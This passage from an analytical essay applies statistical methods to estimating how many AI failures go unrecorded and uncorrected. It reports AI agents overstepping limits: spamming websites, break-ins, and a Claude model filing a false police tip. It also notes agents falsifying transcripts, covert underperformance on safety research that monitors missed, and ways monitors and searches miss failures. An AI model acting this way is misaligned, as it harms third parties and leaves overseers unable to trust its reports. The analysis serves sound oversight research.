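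| Outside researchers | Edit history of one wiki | About 17,000 posts | Late May to 4 September | The researchers |

Once outsiders knew about the wiki, they found more cases like it. By 10 September, six independent investigations had found that OpenAI's agents had used more than 10 other websites in a similar way, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). Reuters described the activity as closer to spam than to hacking.

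In October Anthropic disclosed some milder failures. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and Claude filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes a separate incident in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website, which Anthropic has not named, when it should have stopped before submitting them.

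Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after Claude sent it, and published its own report two days later. A spam filter had caught the tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), so the police had little chance to notice it themselves. The filter prevented most of the harm, but it also kept the tip from the people most likely to question it.

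Of the five known intrusions, the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's four incidents, only the breach was public before the developers started searching. At most 20% of such intrusions had therefore been recorded by mid-July, and fewer if others remain undiscovered. Five cases are too few for a general estimate, but some of these intrusions went unrecorded for months even though they were break-ins at real organisations, which one might expect somebody to notice.

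The searches also distort trends. Incidents from January and April entered the record between July and September, so a graph by disclosure date would show a summer surge partly caused by the searches. Plotting incidents by the date they happened avoids this, but the most recent months will show too few incidents until somebody searches them.

### Why lookalikes are mostly conspicuous

People design a look-back search around a failure they already know about, and they usually know about it because it left clear traces. Anthropic's wider search began with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. That was a sensible way to find intrusions, but it would miss a wrong medicine dose or a biased credit score. OpenAI says it used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitor's recall for the types of behaviour seen in the incident. The monitor's recall for other types may not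 have improved.

In the earlier example of 100 conspicuous failures and 900 diffuse ones, suppose a look-back search finds 80% of the unrecorded conspicuous failures but only 1% of the unrecorded diffuse ones, and the developer publishes everything it finds.

| | Conspicuous | Diffuse | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the record before the search | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| Added by the search | 40 | 9 | 49 |
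| In the record afterwards | 90 | 18 | 108 |
| Corrected, among those in the record | 72 | 1.8 | 73.8 |

The record nearly doubles, but the apparent correction rate only falls from 69% to 68%, and the true rate is still 17%. If the developer also repairs the failures that the search found, both rates will rise, but the true rate will rise by less than five percentage points because the search found only 49 of the 1,000 failures.

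After the search, people choose what to report. Anthropic said it had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", so it may have found milder ones. METR staff judged more than 100 solutions to test problems to be cheating, but METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It also includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Those counts probably depend more on how much each company publishes than on how often its models misbehave.

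The size of a search is a poor guide to how rare the failures are. Anthropic's July search found intrusions in about one run in 23,500. The wider search, including the fourth incident, found them in about one transcript in 69 million, a rate almost 3,000 times lower. The rate was lower because the wider search covered a vast number of transcripts in which an intrusion was much less likely, not because Claude had become safer.

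Logs can also be hard to interpret, or wrong. METR (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face breach and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. Small-scale falsifications by the agents affected roughly 7% of the transcripts, and METR warned that finding all the relevant activity was not trivial.

Further investigation can change the diagnosis of a failure, and with it the grade of correction. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the connection should have been closed. By September, it had concluded that the models had also shown biased reasoning about whether their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

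Closing the connection fixes the operational fault but doesn't change the models' tendencies. In a simulation based on one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The simulation was designed to provoke such behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. They suggest that the newer models are less prone to severely harmful actions but still sometimes take them.

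### Planting failures to measure recall

A search that finds 30 failures could have found nearly all of those in the logs or only a small share. To estimate the share, someone can plant known failures in the logs, without telling the reviewers which they are, and count how many the reviewers find. Ecologists who study wind farms similarly leave bird and bat carcasses under the turbines and check what share the search teams find, because the teams' raw counts would understate the number of deaths.

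Suppose a developer plants 50 failures in a set of logs. The reviewers find 20 of them, along with 30 real failures. Their recall on the planted failures is 20/50, or 40%. If they found the same share of the real ones, then

real failures = 30 / 0.40 = 75

and they missed 45.

This is the two-list formula from capture–recapture in another form. The planted failures are one list of 50, the failures the reviewers found are another list of 50, and 20 failures are on both. The formula gives 50 × 50 / 20 = 125 failures in total, and subtracting the 50 planted ones leaves 75. Planting avoids the problem of shared sources, because whoever plants the failures doesn't share information with the people looking for them.

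Fifty planted failures give only a rough measure of recall. If reviewers find 20 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 28% to 54%, which puts the number of real failures between about 56 and 109. Chance also affects how many of the real failures the reviewers find, and allowing for that widens the range to roughly 50 to 120. Planting 200 failures and finding 80 would narrow the 56–109 range to between 64 and 90.

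The estimate also depends on the 30 unplanted failures having been classified correctly. If a second reviewer decides that five of them were acceptable replies, the estimate drops from 75 to about 63.

### When planted failures are too easy

The largest error usually comes from planted failures that are easier or harder to spot than real ones. Someone who writes a failure for a test is likely to make it a clear example. Copies of real past failures are probably too easy to spot as well, since somebody has already found the originals. The table holds the number of real failures found at 30 and varies the share of real failures that the reviewers can recognise.

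| Recall on real failures | Estimated real failures | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, the same as for planted ones | 75 | 45 |
| 30% | 100 | 70 |
| 20% | 150 | 120 |
| 10% | 300 | 270 |

The estimate will be too high if planted failures are harder to spot than real ones. But most of the likely mistakes make them easier to spot, so the true number is probably above 75.

Measuring recall separately for each kind of failure removes some of this error. Suppose that 25 of the planted failures were conspicuous and 25 were diffuse, and the reviewers found 18 of the conspicuous ones (72%) but only two of the diffuse ones (8%). Of the 30 real failures they found, 24 were conspicuous and six were diffuse. The estimate becomes

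24 / 0.72 + 6 / 0.08 = 33 + 75 = 108

The same 20 planted and 30 real finds now imply 108 real failures instead of 75, because the single recall of 40% was too low for conspicuous failures and much too high for diffuse ones. The new estimate is less precise, though, because the search found only two of the 25 planted diffuse failures. The number of real diffuse failures could be anywhere from about 24 to 270. A developer that cares about diffuse failures should plant many more of them.

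Planting too many failures at once can also make reviewers read more carefully than they normally would, which makes the measured recall too high. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a real failure and the developer plants 50 in a batch of 5,000, reviewers will meet a failure about once in every 100 conversations and may become more alert. Spreading the planted failures over several months of ordinary review is slower but more realistic.

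Reviewers also can't detect missing logs by planting failures only in the logs they review. Doing so would not have exposed the gap in Anthropic's July search, which didn't cover the transcripts containing the fourth incident. If the logs contain 80% of real failures and reviewers find 40% of those, they find 32% of the total. Finding 30 failures would then imply about 94 in all, instead of the 75 implied by the 40% rate alone.

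A developer can test the whole process by planting failures earlier, for example by having test accounts receive bad replies in the live service, and then checking whether those replies reach a reviewer. This also shows how many are lost when the company deletes old logs. Wind-farm ecologists have a similar problem because scavengers eat some carcasses before anyone can count them, so they also measure how long carcasses last.

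### Hiding cases that are already known

Instead of inventing failures, developers can test a search by hiding real ones from the people who design it. Anthropic's wider search came close to such a test. It rediscovered all four known incidents, for a measured recall of 100%. Even if the test had been fair, four cases would be too few to estimate recall precisely, because a search that finds only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time.

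It was also not quite a fair test, because the company already knew what the incidents looked like when it planned the wider search, and all four came from tests that the same outside partner had built. The four incidents are good evidence that the search could recognise that type of intrusion, but much weaker evidence that it could recognise other kinds of failure.

The estimate of a search's recall depends heavily on which known cases are hidden from its designers. Suppose a developer knows of 30 intrusions and 10 wrongly submitted forms. If it hides a random half of the 40, the designers will still see examples of both kinds, and their search might find 18 of the 20 hidden cases, or 90%. If it instead hides all 10 forms, so that the designers see only intrusions, the search might find three of the 10, or 30%. The 30% is a better guide than the 90% to how well the search would find an unfamiliar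 kind of failure, although no hidden case can represent a kind that nobody has thought of.

A search that finds one kind of failure well may not find another. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed one model's covert underperformance on safety research. A developer that tested its search only on break-ins could report high recall without knowing how much deliberately poor work the search was missing. Developers should therefore publish recall separately for each kind of failure they planted or hid, with the number of cases behind each figure, and list the kinds they did not test.

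## Working out an adjusted correction rate

Knowing how many failures are missing from the record doesn't settle how many of them anyone corrected. The true correction rate is an average of the rates for recorded and unrecorded failures, weighted by how many there are of each:

true rate = r × a + (1 − r) × u

Here r is the recorded share, a is the apparent correction rate and u is the correction rate among unrecorded failures. An analyst can measure a by grading a random sample of the record, and can estimate r from overlapping lists, independent totals, samples of ordinary use or planted failures. Estimating u is harder because nobody has a list of the unrecorded failures.

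### Bounds that assume nothing

Whatever happened to the unrecorded failures, u lies between 0 and 1, so the true rate lies between ra and ra + (1 − r). The economist Charles Manski has worked on such bounds since the late 1980s, originally for surveys with missing answers. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the width of the range equals the missing share.

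In the example of 1,000 failures, r is 5.9% and a is 69%, so the true correction rate lies between 4% and 98%. It is 4% if the 41 documented corrections are the only ones that happened, and 98% if developers also corrected all 941 failures that nobody recorded.

More reporting narrows the range slowly. If every inclusion probability doubled, r would be 11.8% and the range would still run from 8% to 96%. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend Manski's bounds for research that uses AI incident databases, because those databases over-represent highly visible events. They note that the range widens as the unreported fraction grows, but they don't calculate any bounds.

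### Narrowing the range with assumptions

Researchers often avoid a range this wide by assuming that data are *missing at random*, which here means that developers correct unrecorded failures exactly as often as recorded ones. The true rate would then be 69%. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible when researchers only observe the cases that happen to reach them, as the compilers of news-based databases do.

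A weaker assumption is that developers correct unrecorded failures no more often than recorded ones. Then *u* is at most *a*, and the range becomes 4% to 69%. The assumption is plausible because a developer can't deliberately correct a failure that nobody has noticed, and because publicity adds pressure to act.

A case from November 2026 fits this assumption. Researchers at the company Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that fixes were available for the five flaws the researchers had publicly identified, but many of those they had disclosed privately had not yet been fixed. Security researchers often wait for a fix before publishing, so the fixes may have led to the publicity rather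 than the reverse. The assumption holds either way, because it concerns only which group has the higher correction rate.

An analyst can go further by assuming a limit on how much the two groups differ. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) takes a similar approach to COVID-19, tightening its upper limits on infection by restricting how selective testing could have been. For AI failures, the analyst might assume that u is at least a tenth, or at least a third, of a.

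| Assumption about unrecorded failures | True correction rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4% to 98% |
| Developers correct them no more often than recorded ones | 4% to 69% |
| The same, but at least a tenth as often | 11% to 69% |
| The same, but at least a third as often | 26% to 69% |
| Developers correct them exactly as often | 69% |

The true rate in the example is 17%, so the last two rows are wrong. Developers in the example correct unrecorded failures only a fifth as often as recorded ones, so the assumption "at least a third as often" is false, though it may sound cautious. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, a pattern Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

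### Italy's infections in 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments knew the infection rate only among people who had taken a test, most of whom had symptoms or a known contact. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) used those test results to calculate a range for the infection rate in the whole population. By 6 April 2020 Italy had tested about 1.2% of its population. With no assumption about the other 98.8%, the range would have been almost 99 percentage points wide. They then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which narrowed the range to between 0.3% and 51%.

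Although only 18% of the Italian tests came back positive, the ceiling is 51% because Manski and Molinari allowed for up to 40% of the negative results being wrong. Unclear gradings raise the ceiling on a correction rate in the same way. In the earlier sample of 200 recorded failures, the unclear gradings meant that the apparent rate could be as high as 82%. The ceiling for the true rate is then also 82%, even if we assume that developers correct unrecorded failures no more often than recorded ones.

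A random survey gave a much more precise answer. *Measuring Resilience and Fatality Rate During the First Wave of COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a national antibody survey, carried out between 25 May and 15 July, which found that 2.5% of Italians had had the virus. The share of people who have ever had an infection can't fall over a few weeks, so if the survey was accurate, the April figure was at most about 2.5%. The range of 0.3% to 51% was therefore correct, but its midpoint would have been at least ten times too high as a best guess, because a worst-case range gives no information about which values inside it are more likely.

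The survey also shows that a multiplier taken from one population can be wrong for another. *Occupational Exposure in the Lombardy Region (Italy) to SARS-CoV-2 Infection* reports that the survey implied six times as many infections as Italy's surveillance system had recorded. The ratio was about eight in Lombardy but closer to five in Veneto and Emilia-Romagna.

### Auditing the unrecorded failures

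The equivalent for AI is to draw unrecorded failures at random and find out what became of them. Suppose auditors draw 200 from the 941 in the example and establish that developers corrected 27, or 13.5%. Then

true rate = 0.059 × 0.69 + 0.941 × 0.135 = 0.17

Sampling error puts u between about 9% and 19%, which puts the true rate between 13% and 22%. The sample of 200 cases narrows the range for the true rate from 94 percentage points to nine.

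Because there is no list of unrecorded failures, the auditors have to sample conversations or decisions, pick out the failures, and discard any already in the record. If they recognise 90% of the conspicuous failures but only 30% of the diffuse ones, they will find a correction rate of about 20% among the unrecorded failures, and the adjusted rate will be 23% instead of 17%. Planting failures in the sample would reveal this problem and let the auditors correct for it.

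Researchers also need a way to assess corrections that were never announced. For a chatbot, they can send the current version the same request many times and compare its failure rate with the old version's. For a credit model, they would need access to the model or to its recent decisions.

### Reporting the result

Varying one input at a time shows how much each one affects the result. The table starts from the audited estimate of 17%.

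| Input | Range tried | True correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded share, r | 0.6% to 30% | 14% to 30% |
| Apparent correction rate, a | 50% to 90% | 16% to 18% |
| Correction rate among unrecorded failures, u | 5% to 50% | 9% to 51% |

When the record holds only a small share of failures, the adjusted rate depends almost entirely on u. Measuring the apparent rate carefully adds little precision. Determining whether the record holds 0.6% or 6% of failures also adds little, since it changes the adjusted rate by only three percentage points.

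An analyst who can't say whether a chatbot fails 10,000 or ten million times a year may still be able to estimate what fraction of those failures the developer corrected, provided somebody can sample them. This is useful because Mengesha and colleagues recommend not estimating total harm when its plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, and that would rule out an estimate for many AI failures.

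A report should give the range, the grade of correction, the cut-off date and the assumption that matters most. Without an audit, the example would read: "Developers had changed the system after between 4% and 69% of these failures by the end of 2026. The upper figure depends on the assumption that they corrected unrecorded failures no more often than recorded ones; without that assumption, it would be 98%." With the audit, it would read: "Developers had changed the system after about 17% of these failures by the end of 2026, with a range of 13% to 22% for sampling error, assuming the auditors found diffuse failures as easily as conspicuous ones."

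A wide range can still settle a decision, although some statisticians find such ranges useless. By Manski's account, William Cochran helped to propose worst-case calculations for surveys in 1954 but later dismissed them because the numbers were too large. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to pay $400,000 for extra testing before release, which would prevent all 1,000 failures it expects next year. Without the testing, each failure will cost $1,000 if uncorrected and nothing if corrected, so the developer will lose $310,000 at a correction rate of 69% and $960,000 at a rate of 4%. Testing could therefore be a $90,000 mistake, and skipping it could be a $560,000 one. Manski favours the choice whose worst possible mistake is smallest, a rule called *minimax regret*. Under this rule, the developer should test, whereas a developer that relied on 69% as its best estimate would skip the testing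 because it would expect to lose only $310,000 without it.

### Do the conspicuous failures matter most?

Someone could accept this arithmetic but object that it gives minor failures the same weight as serious ones. A diffuse failure may be a slightly misleading sentence, while a conspicuous one may cause a death. If the record holds the failures that matter, its correction rate may be the one to use.

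There is a condition under which this is exactly right. Give each failure a severity w. Using the earlier notation, in which p is a failure's inclusion probability, c is its chance of correction and E is an average over all failures, the severity-weighted true rate is E[wc] / E[w]. If severity is proportional to inclusion probability, so that w = kp for some constant k, the k cancels and leaves

E[kpc] / E[kp] = E[pc] / E[p]

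which is the apparent correction rate. With any other weights, the two rates agree only by coincidence.

In the example, a conspicuous failure is 50 times as likely as a diffuse one to reach the record, so it must also be 50 times as severe. The 100 conspicuous failures then have a total weight of 5,000, and the ones developers corrected account for 4,000 of that. The 900 diffuse failures have a total weight of 900, and the corrected ones account for 90. The weighted correction rate is 4,090 / 5,900, or 69%.

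| Severity of a conspicuous failure relative to a diffuse one | Severity-weighted true rate |
|---|---|
| 500 to 1 | 79% |
| 50 to 1 | 69% |
| 10 to 1 | 47% |
| 1 to 1 | 17% |
| 1 to 5 | 12% |

The reply is therefore a claim about a ratio, and whoever makes it has to justify that ratio. The claim is most believable where the harm creates the record. If a robotaxi kills a pedestrian, there will be a police report, a regulator's file and a news story, but there will usually be none of these if it brakes too sharply. Someone estimating how often companies respond to fatal crashes can therefore reasonably rely on the record.

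The probability of being recorded can't stay proportional to severity at the top of the scale, because a probability can't exceed 1 and severity has no such limit. A failure that kills 100 people is far worse than one that kills a single person, but if both are certain to be recorded, they count equally in the record. Even when recording is far from certain, its probability can rise much more slowly than severity, as it did for deaths at sea in Zens and Sigman's study.

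Some severe harms also leave few records. Canadian hospitals rarely reported life-threatening skin reactions, and conversations in which a chatbot encourages suicide are private.

Diffuse harms can be large because a single fault affects many people. Given the earlier inclusion probabilities, the record weights the shocking chatbot reply and the biased credit-scoring model correctly only if the reply does about 72 times as much harm. If the model wrongly refuses 20,000 people and each loses $500, the loss is $10 million, so the reply would have to do $720 million of damage, which is hard to imagine. Relative to the shocking reply, the record probably also underweights hiring tools that reject qualified applicants and chatbots that slowly make users dependent.

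The condition also assumes that recording a failure doesn't affect whether anyone fixes it. Where publicity causes the repair, the apparent rate is misleading even if severity is proportional to inclusion probability. In the earlier case of 1,000 identical failures, the two were proportional because neither varied, yet the apparent rate was 70% and the true rate about 13.5%.

### Quiet fixes

Developers also repair many faults without announcing it, and each quiet repair of an unrecorded failure raises u.

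Such repairs do happen. In July 2025 Zack Korman, the technology chief of a software start-up, noticed that Microsoft's Copilot assistant could summarise a company document without leaving the usual entry in the audit log. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Microsoft apparently began rolling out a fix within a week of Korman's report. On 14 August Microsoft told Korman that it didn't plan to inform customers. The fault reached the record because Korman went public, and the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists a news story about it from 20 August. If Korman had kept quiet, no database would have contained this corrected failure.

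Two more cases involve cars. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices for its Autopilot system* (2021) describes a software update that Tesla sent out in late September 2021 to help its cars detect emergency lights in the dark. NHTSA was already investigating a dozen crashes into parked emergency vehicles. The agency told Tesla that an update that fixes a safety defect requires a recall notice, and asked why it hadn't filed one.

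Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns robotaxis that hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo says its engineers were already working on the problem when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. They had updated the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, but Waymo didn't file the recall until 12 May 2025, and it said it filed to fulfil its reporting obligations. For more than four months, a coder looking for a recall notice would have found none, even though Waymo had already addressed the fault.

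NHTSA knew about the collisions in both car cases before the companies' updates became public, so these repairs are more relevant to *a* than to *u*. They suggest that coders miss some corrections of *recorded* failures. The Copilot repair was the kind that raises *u*, at least until Korman published.

These cases can't show how common quiet fixes are, because we know only about those that somebody exposed or a regulator forced developers to disclose. For the true rate in the example to reach 69%, developers would have to correct 69% of the 941 unrecorded failures, or about 652. They corrected about 129, so the objection holds only if they also made more than 500 further repairs that nobody outside heard about.

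The requirement is much easier to meet when the apparent rate is low. With an apparent rate of 25%, roughly what Xiao and colleagues' coding of AIAAIC implies, developers would need to correct only about 235 of the 941. The assumption that they correct unrecorded failures no more often than recorded ones is therefore much safer at 69% than at 25%. An analyst who starts from the low documented rates should report the range both with and without that assumption.

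A developer that wants credit for quiet fixes could open its internal fault tracker to an auditor. The auditor should draw entries at random, including unresolved ones, and check that each claimed repair works. Dated release notes would also help if they show that a repair came before any outside report, and so would mandatory defect reports like Waymo's, which must include dates. Outsiders can collect failures that nobody has publicised and test each new version of a model for them.

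The fix rate in the tracker will not equal u, however. Suppose the tracker contains 200 of the 941 unrecorded failures and the developer has fixed 150 of them, or 75%. If nobody at the company noticed the other 741 and none of them went away by accident, u is only 16% and the true rate is 19%.

Better detection could bring more of those 741 into the tracker. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that AI reviewers diagnose misbehaviour across millions of conversations, including some that seemed imperceptible to users. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. A company with such a system could repair many faults before anyone complains. To show that it had done so, it would need to publish how many faults it found and how many it fixed.

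### Failures that surface later

Someone may discover and repair an unrecorded failure next year, in which case counting it as uncorrected today seems premature.

Old software bugs show how long discovery can take. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* mentions a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, both of which Anthropic found using its Claude Mythos Preview model. These were not AI failures, but faults in AI systems could also go undetected until search methods improve.

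Delay distorts a correction rate in two opposite ways. Recent discoveries lower the rate because developers haven't had time to act on them. Suppose people find 100 failures a month for a year, and developers fix 60% of them, always six months after discovery. At the end of the year, developers will have fixed 360 of the 1,200, or 30%. If a new search method raises discoveries to 500 a month for the last six months, the rate will be 360 out of 3,600, or 10%. Developers are equally fast in both cases and will eventually fix 60% of the failures.

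Something like this is probably happening on the page where Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. Maintainers will presumably patch many of the others, and some ship fixes without publishing an advisory, so 12% probably understates the share they will eventually patch. Manski and Molinari warned of a similar problem with the virus. Severe illness often developed a week or two after infection, so the rate on any given day could understate the eventual one.

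Slow discovery raises the recorded correction rate. Suppose half of this year's failures surface within a month and developers correct 80% of them, while the other half surface after three years and developers correct 10%. A year from now, the record will contain only the quick half, and its correction rate will be 80%. The rate will fall to 45% once the slow half has surfaced.

An analyst can correct for recent discoveries in the same way as for the "kept fixed" grade, by counting only failures found long enough ago for a full follow-up. In the example with the surge, leaving out everything found in the last six months gives the right answer of 60%. Slow discovery is harder to correct for. An analyst can group failures by the year they began, revise each year's figures as old failures are found, and use the size of past revisions to judge how incomplete the recent years are. This works only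 if failures are being found at about the same pace as before, and a new search method can easily change that pace.

A late correction is also less useful than a prompt one. According to heise online, another researcher had described the Copilot logging problem at a security conference in August 2024, about a year before Microsoft acted. The repair restored the log for later requests, but companies can't recover entries that Copilot never wrote. A fault that produces 1,000 bad replies a month produces 24,000 if the repair takes two years. An analyst who counts late repairs as corrections should therefore report the delay alongside the correction rate.

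### What would count against unseen failures

A sceptic can also object that the theory of hidden failures can't be disproved, because its supporters can count any failures a search finds as confirmation and explain an empty search by saying the failures are better hidden. Mowshowitz is open to this objection when he remarks on thezvi that a model might be escaping its sandbox for other reasons without anyone finding out, because he gives no way to check.

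The charge doesn't apply to a claim with a number in it, though it is fair against "there may be failures we don't know about". Suppose someone claims that one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous medicine dose that nobody has noticed, and reviewers who find 60% of planted failures check 100,000 random conversations. If the claim is true, they should find about six cases. The chance of finding none would be roughly one in 400, so an empty result would be strong evidence against the claim. If the reviewers find only 10% of planted failures, they should expect one case and would find none 37% of the time, so an empty result would be very little evidence against it.

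The claim that developers neglect unrecorded failures is just as testable. If auditors drew 200 of these failures at random and found that developers had corrected 130, u would be 65%, with a range of about 58% to 71%. The adjusted rate would be 65%, close to the apparent 69%, and selection bias would be a minor problem for that kind of failure. If several independent lists from different kinds of source contained almost exactly the same failures, that would be evidence against a large missing share.

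The GPT-5.4 audit by Williams and colleagues found no new kind of misbehaviour, and Anthropic's widest search found no further intrusions as severe as the four it already knew about. Both results are evidence against there being many unseen failures of the kinds those searches could detect. However, none of those four intrusions had been public before the company started looking.

Anyone making such a claim should state the kind of failure, the period and the grade of correction before seeing the results, because otherwise they can explain away any result. Someone who believes in hidden failures can say after an empty search that the failures must be subtler, or after finding a high correction rate that the developer only patched the symptoms. Mowshowitz makes the second complaint about OpenAI's repairs. It may be right, but it concerns a different grade of correction and needs its own test.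 A developer's defenders can also explain away unfavorable results, by crediting the developer with quiet fixes that nobody can inspect.

Assuming that there are no hidden failures until somebody finds them means setting r to 100%, which is a strong assumption about the record and needs as much evidence as any other value. The sceptic might still prefer it as the simpler theory, but Manski rejects simplicity as a way of choosing between theories that fit the data equally well, and says he knows of no serious reason to think that simpler theories are more often true. In the example, the same 59 records are compatible with a true correction rate of 4% and with one of 98%.

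Some failures may be impossible to find with any current sample, audit or search. No finding could count against a claim about those failures, so nobody should estimate how many there are. An analyst can explicitly exclude them from the count and report a correction rate for the failures that somebody could in principle have found.
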